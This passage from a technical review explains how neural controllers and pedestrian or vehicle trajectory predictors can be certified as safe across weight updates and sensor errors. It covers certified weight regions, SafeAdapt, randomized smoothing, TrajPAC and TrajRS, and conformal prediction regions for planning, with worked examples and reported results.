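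All of these problems involved small changes to a single image, so the results may not apply to video or to a robot's changing state. The slowdowns still matter for a robot, because a method that usually saves time but sometimes adds 10 per cent can miss a deadline that a proof from scratch would have met. Developers should therefore plan for the case where no earlier result helps.

### When a proof fails or arrives late

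The robot's software decides when a weight update takes effect, so the robot can keep operating with the old weights while it verifies the new ones on a copy. If the proof fails or takes too long, the robot discards the update or waits. If a proof took 0.4 seconds, the wrist predictor, which updates 20 times a second, would run about eight updates behind. That delay is small for a network that adapts to gradual changes over minutes. The old weights remain usable only while their own proof covers the current inputs, so the robot has to keep checking the inputs.

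If inputs change and the new proof is late, the robot may continue only while its inputs stay inside the last set proved safe. The switch to a backup controller must finish before the inputs leave that set. If they will stay inside it for another 0.5 seconds and the switch takes 0.2 seconds, the new proof must be ready within 0.3 seconds.

A partial proof can still be useful. If the verifier has proved the property for 97 per cent of the input set, the robot can check whether its current input lies in a proved branch and use the network only then. Because measurements contain errors, every value that the true input might have should lie in proved branches. The robot may be able to use the network much less than 97 per cent of the time, since its inputs may often fall in the unproved part. A counterexample in one branch does not invalidate the proofs for the others.

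For some requirements, the robot may not need a new proof. It can compute the network's output for the current measurement and compare it with the limits, which takes almost no time. This check does not cover measurement errors or show whether the next output will be acceptable, so it gives the robot no warning. A proof for a range of inputs can give that warning if the inputs change gradually. When a car enters a dark tunnel, however, the image may leave the proved range in a single step. The car then has to switch to its backup immediately, even if a new proof is already under way.

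## Certifying weight changes in advance

A robot that verifies every weight update during operation may finish the proof too late or have to discard the update. Before deployment, developers can instead compute a certified weight region, in which every set of weights meets the specification. If training produces weights outside the region, the software moves them back inside, so no update needs a new proof.

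Wei and Liu's interval networks also cover a range of weights, but the robot has to verify a new range whenever the weights leave the old one. A region computed in advance is fixed, so the weights have to stay inside it.

### How far one weight can move

In the two-neuron example, let the first weight vary:

y = ReLU(wx) + ReLU(x).

The weight w starts at −2, the input x ranges from −5 to 3, and the output must not exceed 12. If w is negative, the output is −5w at x = −5 and 3 at x = 3, so w can fall to −2.4. If w is positive, the output is at most 3w + 3, so w can rise to 3. The certified region therefore runs from −2.4 to 3.

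Suppose training on a new user's data gives −2.7. The software clips this to −2.4, the nearest value in the region. Clipping takes only one or two comparisons per weight, so even the wrist predictor could easily do it in time. The network adapts less than it would without clipping, but its output never exceeds 12.

If the inputs can reach −6, the output there is −6w, and w cannot fall below −2, its current value. The wider input set therefore leaves no room to lower the weight. The weight can still rise to 3, but that doesn't help a user who needs a stronger response to negative inputs.

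Changes to inputs and weights use up the same safety margin, as they do when a proof is repeated, but certifying in advance requires developers to divide that margin before they know which will change. For example, if they cover inputs down to −5.5, the weight w can fall only to about −2.18.

### The largest region

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) call a certified weight region a locally invariant domain. They measure performance with a score φ, such as the error rate, where lower is better. A connected set T that contains the current weights qualifies if

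E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

Here θ′ is any set of weights in T, x is an input, y is the correct answer, E is the average over the data distribution, and δ is the highest acceptable average score. The current weights must meet the requirement themselves, otherwise no such region exists. A region that contains only the current weights always qualifies, but it rules out any learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore look for the largest one:

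maximise the size of T, subject to E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

This guarantee holds for every set of weights in T, but only on average over inputs, so all the errors that δ allows could fall on one kind of input. A specification of the form f(X) ⊆ Y would not allow any of them.

Finding the largest region is intractable if it can have any shape, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restrict the search to simple shapes. The simplest is a box, which gives each weight its own lower and upper limit. But these limits are fixed, so a weight's range can't widen when another weight moves less. Suppose the example network can also multiply its first neuron's output by a factor v. On inputs from −5 to 3, w = −2.4 with v = 1 is safe, and so is w = −2 with v = 1.2. A box that contains both pairs also contains w = −2.4 with v = 1.2, which is unsafe because the output can reach 14.4.

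A zonotope, a shape whose opposite sides are parallel but may slant, can cut off that corner. For example, every pair (w, v) with negative w, positive v and 2v − w ≤ 4.38 is safe. This includes (−2.38, 1) and (−2, 1.19).

To find a box, their program needs the worst error that any weights in it could produce. It bounds this error by bound propagation with ranges of weights, which costs at most four times as much as running the network normally. It then searches for a box that maximises

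size of the box + λ(δ − bound on the error).

The program alternates between adjusting the box and adjusting the penalty λ, which rises when the error bound exceeds δ. Because accuracy changes in jumps, the search uses a smooth substitute, but the final certificate uses the real accuracy.

The largest box isn't always the most useful. In the two-neuron example, the region from −2.4 to 3 is 5.4 wide, but it lets the current weight decrease by only 0.4. In one test, the boxes that left the most room to learn the next task appeared early in the search. Later boxes were larger mainly because they allowed more change in weights that hardly affected the output. The program therefore saves several boxes during the search, and training uses whichever best suits the new data.

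A network that learns several tasks in turn has to keep its weights inside the certified region for each task, so the permitted region can only shrink as tasks are added. If developers keep some data from the earlier tasks, they can compute a new region around the current weights, which may allow larger changes.

### Judging the error from a limited sample

Developers can't calculate the average over all future inputs, so they measure it on N examples and leave a margin for chance. For an error rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives the condition

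worst error on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N)),

where 1 − β is the confidence. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10 per cent, the worst error on the sample must therefore be at most 6.1 per cent. Chebyshev's inequality, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for scores without fixed limits, could require a margin of up to 7.1 points here.

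As with other statistical guarantees, the examples have to match actual use. Developers also need separate examples for finding the box and for certifying it, because a box fitted to particular examples will look safer on them than it is. Saving several boxes widens the margin further, to 5.1 points if developers use the same 1,000 examples to certify ten boxes at once.

### Results on digits, photographs and text

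The experiments cover classification tasks, not robots. In one, a small image network learned handwritten digits two at a time. When the network was told which pair of digits to choose between, every method designed to prevent forgetting worked. Without that information, accuracy fell as the network learned more pairs. The certified method was competitive with the others and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy.

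The certified region can leave the network very little room to learn. In the hardest version of the digit test, the network reached only 20 per cent accuracy on its second pair of digits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a small sample of the second task to find the weights that mattered most for it. They froze the other 82.5 per cent of the weights and computed a box for the ones that mattered, and accuracy rose to 73 per cent. Without a sample of the second task, the best result from freezing weights was 39 per cent. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that exoskeleton developers should record data from some varied users before computing a region.

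In a timing test with two digit tasks, the certified method took 43 seconds and ordinary training took 16. Finding the box took 13 of the 27 extra seconds.

For photographs, they trained a larger network, ResNet18, on one task, then updated only the final classifying layers. In one setting, the certified method was more accurate than the alternatives, but its guaranteed minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the alternatives achieved. For text, they trained one layer to detect hate speech from the outputs of fixed language models, then updated it on five other datasets. The updates preserved a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original data, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on the new data.

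The bounds become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and ranges in early layers contribute most to this, so a certified region may allow almost no change to those layers. Updating only the last layers avoids this weakness. Loose bounds can exclude safe weights even in the two-neuron network. If the verifier adds the two neurons' peaks, it gets an upper bound of −5w + 3 for negative w and can certify only weights of −1.8 or above. This excludes the current weight of −2, which is safe.

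If a network adapts only its last layer, its output for any given input is a weighted sum of fixed numbers. The output bounds for a range of weights are then exact, which suits the wrist predictor. If the inputs also vary, the bounds can become loose again.

For very large networks, developers can test the updated model instead. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) does this for language models with up to 72 billion parameters. Before training, developers declare which inputs the update should affect. After training, they run the old and new models on the same inputs and calculate an upper limit on how often decisions change on undeclared inputs. In some common types of update, only 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions were on declared inputs. With a training method that holds the model to its old decisions on undeclared inputs, a few hundred to a few thousand examples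 were enough to certify that at most 5 per cent of decisions on those inputs had changed.

For a robot that issues ten commands a second, 5 per cent means an average of one changed command every two seconds. The test also doesn't show whether the changed commands are safe.

### SafeAdapt: safe actions in every listed state

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, apply certified weight regions to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from rewards. They call the region a Rashomon set. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three steps:

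1. **Label the unsafe actions.** A program goes through every state of the original task and marks each action that has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. For each state with at least one unsafe action, it lists the safe ones.
2. **Compute the certified region.** Starting from a controller that chooses safely in all the listed states, the program finds a large box of weights that preserve this property.
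3. **Clip the updates.** The controller trains on the new task. After every training step, the software moves any weight outside the box back to the nearest limit.

The box extends equally far above and below each original weight. In the two-neuron example, it would run from −2.4 to −1.6 for inputs from −5 to 3. If the inputs started at −6, it would shrink to the single value −2, leaving no room to adapt.

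The controller gives each action a probability and, in use, takes the most probable one. To ensure this action is safe, SafeAdapt requires the safe actions to have a combined probability above M/(M + 1), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is two thirds. The more probable safe action then has a probability above one third, while the unsafe action's is below one third.

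A combined probability above 0.5 for the safe actions would not be enough to ensure a safe choice. Two safe actions with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 total 0.61, but the controller would still choose an unsafe action whose probability is 0.39, because that is higher than either safe action's probability.

This guarantee is stronger than one based on an average over data because the program checks every listed state. Each listed state must also have at least one safe action. Under these conditions, if the original task starts in a safe state, the controller never enters an unsafe one, however long it runs.

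### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on two small grid games. In Frozen Lake, the controller has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the holes are in different places in the original task and the new one. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, and the apples' positions differ between the two tasks.

The experiments compared SafeAdapt with ordinary retraining and with elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for the original task. The penalty discourages unsafe changes, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

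| Game | Method | Safe choices in listed states, original task | Safe games, original task | Reward, original task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4) | no adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4) | ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4) | elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake (4 × 4) | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
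| Poisoned Apple (5 × 5) | no adaptation | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
| Poisoned Apple (5 × 5) | ordinary retraining | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple (5 × 5) | elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple (5 × 5) | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After ordinary retraining on Frozen Lake, the policy made an unsafe choice in only 12 per cent of the listed states, but nine games in ten were unsafe because one unsafe choice along the route makes the game unsafe. SafeAdapt prevented this without lowering the reward on the new task.

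On Poisoned Apple, every method played the original task safely. The controllers' unsafe choices were all in states they never reached, so the certificate made no difference to the games played. SafeAdapt's reward on the original task fell by more than half. The certificate preserves safety but not reward, so a controller that stands still next to a hole would satisfy it.

On other Frozen Lake maps with up to 64 squares, SafeAdapt remained safe on the original task. On the largest map, it succeeded on the new task 88 per cent of the time, while the other methods reached 100 per cent. Ten pass-or-fail runs would give a multiple of 10 per cent, but 88 per cent fits seven successes in eight runs, so the difference may reflect a single failure.

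### What the certificate leaves open for a new user

SafeAdapt guarantees that an updated controller is still safe on the original task. It doesn't guarantee safety on the new task during or after training, so the controller can fall into the new holes while it learns where they are.

In Frozen Lake, the controller's input includes a number that identifies the task. The certificate covers only inputs marked as the original task, so it doesn't guarantee that the controller's choices on the new task are safe. An exoskeleton whose input similarly identifies the wearer could stay provably safe for its first wearer while learning dangerous movements for the second.

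Changed dynamics cause the same problem even if the user stays the same. If a robot's brakes wear out, an action that the program labelled safe may now end in a collision.

SafeAdapt also requires a finite list of states. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes tests closer to real robots. A simulated running robot has to stay below a speed limit while it repeatedly loses and regains a leg, and a robot arm must not tip over a mug. Existing methods generally failed to preserve both safety and earlier skills. The running robot's state consists of 17 numbers, so even ten values for each would give 10¹⁷ states, far too many to list. A verifier could cover ranges of states instead, but the safety margin would then have to cover variation in states as well as changes in weights.

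*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) avoids the list by testing a sample of situations. The method starts with a simple controller known to be safe and adds a neural network whose output is initially zero. Before each update, it simulates the controller with nearby weights to estimate which changes are safe, then moves the proposed update into the estimated safe region. It tests the result and tries a more cautious update if the test fails.

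In one experiment by Cao and colleagues, a controller had to bring a moving object to rest at a target while learning from a deliberately harmful teacher. Its behaviour became more like the teacher's, but it could still bring the object to rest from the starting states where the original controller could. The experiment doesn't prove safety for all states, because the researchers estimate from samples how quickly safety can change with the weights and test only chosen situations.

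### Changing the physical model and its proof

When the machine or its surroundings change, developers need a proof for the new dynamics. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) shows how to derive one from an old proof. The method starts with equations of motion, a program that defines the allowed actions, a safety requirement and a computer-checked proof. A verification-preserving model update changes the equations and, where necessary, the allowed actions, and adapts the proof to match.

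For example, one update adds an error term to the equations and makes the controller leave more room for it. Another assumes that an obstacle previously treated as stationary can move in a circle, and makes the robot keep clear of the whole circle. Developers usually prepare these updates before deployment because adapting the proofs takes too long during operation.

The robot starts with several possible models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. It discards any model that its observed motion contradicts. Suppose a car is closing in on another at 10 metres per second, and its brakes may slow it by 4, 6 or 8 metres per second squared. Ignoring any delay, it needs 12.5, 8.3 or 6.25 metres respectively to stop closing in, so at first it must stay at least 12.5 metres away. If it then measures a braking rate of 6, it can discard the other two models and reduce the distance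 to 8.3 metres.

The guarantee requires that one of the models is accurate and that the robot always has an action that is safe under all the remaining models. If ice reduces the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 16.7 metres to stop, and none of the three models accounts for this. The problem may not become apparent until the car brakes.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated cruise controller whose commands had an unknown error, which could change between drives. During 1,000 training drives, their controller had no crashes, while an earlier method had 204. The set of models included the correct one in every drive, so the experiment does not show what happens when the correct model is missing.

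Their method ensures safety by restricting the network's actions during operation, as a runtime shield does, and puts no limit on the network's weights. SafeAdapt restricts the weights instead, so it needs no such filter. Developers could combine the two by using the allowed actions from an updated model as labels for a new certified weight region.

However, the current weights may not meet the new requirement. Suppose a heavy trailer reduces a car's braking rate from 6 to 4 metres per second squared. The car is 13 metres behind another, closing in at 10 metres per second, and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Without the trailer, it could hold its speed until the next command and then brake, because that would take only 9.3 metres. With the trailer, that would take 13.5 metres, so the car has to brake immediately. If the network would still hold the car's speed, no certified region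 can contain the current weights. Developers would have to retrain the network until it brakes in time, then compute a new region around the new weights.

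## Certifying trajectory predictors against errors in observed motion

Engineers can label a controller's commands as safe or unsafe because they can work out when a car has to brake, but they can't tell whether a forecast is right when the predictor makes it, since that depends on what someone does next. A pedestrian at a kerb, for example, may cross, wait or turn back. Many predictors therefore randomly sample several forecasts for the same observed motion.

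### Requirements for a forecast

Developers can at least require forecasts to be physically plausible. Wei and Liu's limits on predicted velocity are one such requirement, and *Physical Plausibility-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Locomotion Embodiment* (Taketsugu, 2025) describes a filter that removes implausible walking paths. These checks would not show whether a pedestrian will cross or wait, because both forecasts would pass.

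Another possible requirement is stability, meaning that a small change in the observed positions changes the forecast only slightly. Cameras and tracking software always introduce some error into the positions a vehicle observes. An attacker could also move in a way that misleads the predictor.

Recordings of traffic show what happened next, so developers can require the forecast to stay close to the recorded future despite small changes in the observed motion. But Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) point out in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* that if a tester alters the past path of a car that turned left, the turn may no longer be physically possible from the car's new position and speed. A forecast that the car will go straight would then count as an error, although it is right for the altered path. They therefore alter the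 past and the future together. This problem arises only if the altered path represents a real change in how the car drove, because if it represents a sensor error, the recorded future is still the right answer.

Wei and Liu computed worst-case bounds for a small motion predictor, but current predictors are much larger. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested three neural predictors, all transformers, with between 1.5 and 65 million parameters. Even small transformers were hard to verify in VNN-COMP 2026. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls direct verification of motion planners with millions of neurons intractable. Researchers have therefore turned to methods that only require running the predictor many times.

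### TrajPAC: fitting a simpler model

*TRAJPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of robustness. Let X be the observed paths of a pedestrian and the people nearby, and let X′ be any version of X in which no coordinate changes by more than r. D is the average distance between two paths over the predicted time steps, and s is the largest acceptable distance.

- **Label robustness:** for every X′, every forecast Y satisfies D(Y, recorded future) ≤ s.
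- **Pure robustness:** for every X′, every forecast Y satisfies D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ s for some forecast Ŷ that the predictor can make from X.

Suppose a predictor forecasts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, but she walks into the road. If small measurement errors never change that forecast, the predictor is purely robust but not label-robust.

TrajPAC draws random versions of X′, runs the predictor on each and measures D. It then fits a linear formula to these distances, with the smallest margin λ that covers every sample. For example, the formula might be 0.6 + 5x metres, where x is the error in the latest position, with a margin of 0.1 metres. If x can reach 0.03 metres, the highest estimate is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.85 metres, so the predictor passes if the limit is 1 metre. If the highest estimate exceeds the limit, TrajPAC searches for a real counterexample and returns "unknown" if it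 finds none.

The result is "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Approximately" means that the distance may fall outside the formula's margin for a small share ε of random inputs and forecasts. "Probably" means that this statement itself holds with confidence 1 − η. For eight observed positions and N neighbours, the required number of samples is at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/η) + 16(N + 1) + 1).

With ε and η both at 1 per cent, certifying a prediction takes about 4,300 samples for a person alone and about 36,300 for a person with ten neighbours. To reduce the number of samples, TrajPAC first finds the coordinates that matter most and then refits only their coefficients.

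An exception for 1 per cent of inputs is a serious gap if someone is trying to mislead the predictor, because an attacker would look for those inputs. The errors in the samples are also independent, so the samples would almost never include the error from a misaligned camera, which shifts all eight positions the same way.

### Results on four predictors

Zhang and colleagues tested 15 pedestrian paths from ETH/UCY, a collection of recordings from five public scenes. The predictors used 3.2 seconds of observed movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. Each observed coordinate could be wrong by up to 3 centimetres, and the limit for label robustness was 1 metre. The sampling times in the table were calculated from the reported sampling rates and sample numbers.

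| Predictor | Average error without added noise | Paths with a counterexample to label robustness | Sampling time per path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.43 m | 4 of 15 | about 13 minutes |
| MemoNet | 0.40 m | 2 of 15 | about 6 hours |
| AgentFormer | 0.39 m | 13 of 15 | about 46 minutes |
| MID | 0.30 m | 8 of 15 | about 15 hours |

Accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. MID was the most accurate predictor on these paths but failed on more than half of them, while MemoNet had a larger average error but failed on only two. TrajPAC also tested pure robustness, which here required forecasts to stay within 0.5 metres of the original ones. It found counterexamples in only five of the 60 combinations of predictor and path, so forecasts usually stayed close to the original ones, even where they were too far from what the person did.

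Tests on three paths from the Stanford Drone Dataset, which records people from above, allowed an error of up to 2 pixels in each coordinate and set the limit at 50 pixels. Trajectron++ failed on all three paths, MID failed label robustness on one, and MemoNet passed all three.

All these tests score only the best of 20 forecasts. A predictor can pass even if 19 forecasts keep a pedestrian on the pavement and only one puts her in the road, where she actually went. A vehicle can't pick out the best forecast in advance, because which one is best depends on where she goes.

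The run time of seconds that Zhang and colleagues give for TrajPAC covers only fitting and checking the formula. Because of the time sampling takes, TrajPAC is suited to testing predictors before deployment. Fitting the formula also reveals which inputs matter. In one scene, the latest positions mattered most, and Trajectron++ was most sensitive to two neighbours walking away from the pedestrian.

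### Smoothing a forecast

Randomized smoothing changes the predictor instead of testing it as it is. It adds random noise to many copies of the observed positions, runs the original predictor f on each copy, and combines the results into the forecast that the vehicle uses.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, take the median of each predicted coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the error in the observed path has a total size of at most R, the smoothed forecast stays between two percentiles of the noisy forecasts:

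q(Φ(−R/σ)) ≤ smoothed forecast ≤ q(Φ(R/σ)).

Here q(p) is the value that a share p of the noisy forecasts fall below, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With R = 0.1 metres and σ = 0.2 metres, the limits are the 31st and 69th percentiles. An error of 0.1 metres shifts the distribution of noisy inputs by only half its standard deviation, so the old and new distributions largely overlap and the median can't move far. With σ = 0.4 metres, the limits narrow to the 40th and 60th percentiles, but the extra noise hides more of the person's actual movement.

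Bahari and colleagues also tried the mean, which gave much wider bounds. The formula for these bounds uses only the average forecast and the full range of possible forecasts. If forecasts can range from 0 to 10 metres and average 5, R/σ = 0.5 gives bounds of 3.1 and 6.9 metres, even if all the noisy forecasts are within a few centimetres of each other.

The test on recorded crowds used R = 0.1 metres. This limit applies to the combined error over all nine observed positions, so each position can be off by about 3.3 centimetres if the errors are equal. The table shows the error at the end of a 4.8-second forecast.

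| Predictor | Original error | Error after smoothing | Certified worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, but the certified regions are large. For EqMotion, the final region is a box whose corners are about 1 metre from its centre. This distance grows to 1.21 metres if everyone's observed path may contain errors. In 46 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the predictor, at least one neighbour was inside the certified region around the pedestrian's forecast.

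A denoiser, a small network that cleans each noisy path before the predictor uses it, makes the regions smaller. At a final error of 1.2 metres, it reduced their centre-to-corner distance from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. Bahari and colleagues had reported the same figures in 2024 for a standard signal filter, so it is unclear how much the network adds.

A smoothed forecast takes 100 runs, but a graphics processor can do them in parallel, so the time per forecast rose only from 0.07 to 0.1 seconds. However, the published code takes the percentiles from these 100 runs with no margin for sampling error. To be 95 per cent confident of a single upper limit at σ = 0.2, it would have to use the 78th of the 100 sorted values instead of about the 69th. The real guarantee is therefore somewhat weaker than the one the formula gives, and the regions would have to be larger to meet it.

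The supplement to *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* compares the certified error limit for a smoothed version of EqMotion with the original predictor's error under attack. Adding errors with a total size of 0.1 metres to the observed motion raised the original's final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres, and a stronger attack might raise it further. The certified limit for the smoothed version was 1.87 metres. Smoothing therefore provides a limit that the original predictor lacks, but this comparison doesn't show that it reduces the worst error.

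### TrajRS: a radius for each recorded case

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, fix the acceptable error s and calculate how large a measurement error the predictor can tolerate. They add noise to a recorded path many times and count how often the forecast stays within s of the recorded future. From this count they calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability of an acceptable forecast. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

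R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.3 metres and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.38 metres. TrajRS has one version for the best of several forecasts and another for all possible forecasts, although in practice "all" means at least 99 per cent of the forecasts from each noisy input.

For one pedestrian outside a hotel, TrajRS certified all forecasts of Trajectron++ and MID to a radius of 0.73 metres at s = 2 metres. This was the largest radius the method could certify with σ = 0.3 and 1,000 noisy inputs, so the true radius may be larger. AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate at s = 2 metres, but at s = 3 metres their certified radii were 0.25 and 0.17 metres. For a path in the Stanford Drone Dataset, MID's certified radius was 4.39 pixels at s = 40 pixels and reached the method's limit of 7.29 pixels at s = 60 pixels.

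The 0.73-metre radius is again a combined error, which allows 26 centimetres at each of one person's eight positions if spread equally. But s = 2 metres is a loose requirement, since a forecast with that average error could predict that a pedestrian is on the pavement when she is in the road.

TrajRS's effect on accuracy varied with the predictor and the amount of noise. On ETH/UCY, the average error of the best of 20 forecasts fell slightly for Trajectron++ and rose from 0.21 to as much as 0.59 metres for MemoNet. AgentFormer's error halved to 0.14 metres with little noise but rose to 0.41 metres with the most noise. On the Stanford data, TrajRS made both tested predictors less accurate at every noise level.

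The theorem behind TrajRS guarantees that at least half of the noisy runs will still give acceptable forecasts if the measurement error stays within R, but it doesn't directly guarantee that the single forecast TrajRS returns will be acceptable. The calculation also needs the recorded future, which a vehicle on the road doesn't have. Certifying all forecasts for one path took 1,000 forecasts from each of 1,000 noisy inputs, or a million in total. TrajRS can therefore be used to compare predictors before deployment, whereas the median method can give a vehicle bounds while it drives.

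Results for vehicle predictors are less complete. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, tested smoothing without computing certificates. On recordings of German roundabouts, an attack that could move a car's path by up to 0.25 metres raised Trajectron++'s average error from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing the positions reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres but raised the error without an attack to 0.34 metres. For another predictor, ADAPT, noise on the positions nearly tripled the error without an attack, while noise on the underlying accelerations and steering slightly reduced it. Random shifts in position can produce jagged paths that no car could drive, which may explain why they increased ADAPT's error so much. It is not yet known whether certified regions for vehicles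 would be small enough to be useful.

### Stable forecasts that are wrong

A predictor that always forecasts that pedestrians will stand still is perfectly stable but dangerous whenever someone crosses. Stability can also conflict with reacting quickly. If a person waiting at a kerb starts to walk, accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, she moves only 8 centimetres in the first 0.4 seconds, the interval between observations. Her observed path therefore differs by less than 0.1 metres from that of someone still waiting. With R = 0.1 metres, the certified region must contain the smoothed forecasts for both people, so either the region is large or the predictor reacts late.

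The median can also match neither future when the noisy forecasts split between two. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median may run straight through it. TrajRS avoids this by returning one of the predictor's own forecasts. Bahari and colleagues can bound each of 20 alternative forecasts separately, but the error they report for this version uses only the alternative with the best certified result against the recorded future.

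These guarantees apply only to the smoothed predictor, so a vehicle loses them if it uses the faster original. The median method suits predictors that adapt to individual people because it calculates new bounds for every forecast with the current weights. Updating the network therefore doesn't make the bounds outdated. The results of TrajPAC and TrajRS, by contrast, hold only for the recorded paths and the weights that the researchers tested.

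None of the three methods covers a change in how people behave. A predictor trained on drivers who stop at pedestrian crossings may make wrong forecasts in a city where many don't, even if the vehicle's sensors measure every position perfectly. A new road layout can cause the same problem. Conformal prediction bounds the error between forecasts and what people actually do, but it relies on assumptions about how similar new traffic is to old. Large tracking errors are also outside the guarantee. If the software confuses two pedestrians, an observed path can jump by a metre, ten times the radius that Bahari and colleagues certify.

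### From forecasts to collisions

None of the studies of TrajPAC, TrajRS or median smoothing tests whether certified robustness reduces collisions. The closest evidence is an experiment in which Bahari and colleagues simulated a robot moving through a crowd. Noise of size 0.2 in the robot's observations raised its collision rate from 13.1 to 21.0 per cent, and their denoiser reduced it to 15.1 per cent. This supports denoising the observations, but it does not test certification because the robot used neither the median forecast nor the certified region.

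Bouzidi and colleagues combined several predictors with two planners in a driving simulator and found that predictors that were more accurate on recordings did not always lead to better driving. Consistency from one forecast to the next also mattered, and in some cases a predictor with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters did as well or better. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) attributes much of the gap between accuracy on recordings and driving performance to the reactions of other drivers. On the road, a forecast changes what the vehicle does, which changes how others move, but in a recording their movements are fixed.

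The result also depends on how often the vehicle replans. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports results for two models, neither of which had a certificate. The model trained on recordings had more collisions when it replanned more often than every two seconds, while the model trained in closed loop did best when it replanned every second.

Smoothing might make successive forecasts more consistent, but anyone designing a collision test would also have to decide how the planner uses the certified region. A planner that avoids the whole region would keep further away from people. If the regions were as large as those for EqMotion, it might also brake for many pedestrians who are only walking past.

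## Statistical error bounds for predicted trajectories when traffic changes

Conformal prediction bounds the whole prediction error, whereas a robustness certificate covers only sensor errors. Conformal prediction uses past errors to construct a region around each new forecast. The planner, the program that chooses the vehicle's path, keeps the vehicle outside that region.

### From past errors to a safe distance

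The standard version, split conformal prediction, uses separate recordings for training the predictor and for calibrating the region. Developers run the trained predictor on n calibration trajectories and measure one error on each, such as the distance between the predicted and the actual position one second ahead. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and use the error with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

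as the radius of the region. Here α is the acceptable miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 trajectories and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8 metres and the vehicle must stay at least 0.5 metres from a pedestrian, the planner keeps it 1.3 metres from her predicted position.

The formula comes from counting places in a sorted list of errors. If the new trajectory comes from the same traffic as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It exceeds the 90th old error only if it takes one of the last ten, which has a 10 per cent chance. The radius is larger for a less accurate predictor.

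The 90 per cent coverage is an average over the calibration sets that developers might have collected. By chance, some sets give too small a radius. With 99 trajectories per set, about one set in 20 gives true coverage below 85 per cent.

The regions must hold throughout a drive. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, therefore divide the acceptable miss rate equally among the time steps. This relies on the union bound: the chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For 95 per cent coverage over 20 steps, each step may miss with a probability of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. A finite radius with this guarantee requires the rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.9975⌉ to be no greater than n, so developers need at least 399 calibration trajectories. With exactly 399, the radius at each step is the largest calibration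 error at that step.

They tested this with three simulated pedestrians, 2,000 calibration trajectories and 20 steps. The pedestrians stayed inside the regions at every step in 498 of 500 test cases (99.6 per cent), above the required 95 per cent. The union bound is conservative because a forecast that is wrong at one step is usually wrong at the next.

The planner can also make a new plan at each step from the latest forecasts. Only the region for the next step then has to contain the actual position, and the vehicle can take a more direct route. However, the guarantee requires the planner to find a permitted path at every step, and large regions can leave no such path.

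In a second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians and broke the distance rule in one of 100 runs. Each run had 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the allowed 5 per cent miss rate by only 30 because they had few calibration trajectories. Over 60 steps, the union bound then allows a miss rate of 10 per cent, so the guarantee for a whole run is 90 per cent at best.

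### What new traffic does to the guarantee

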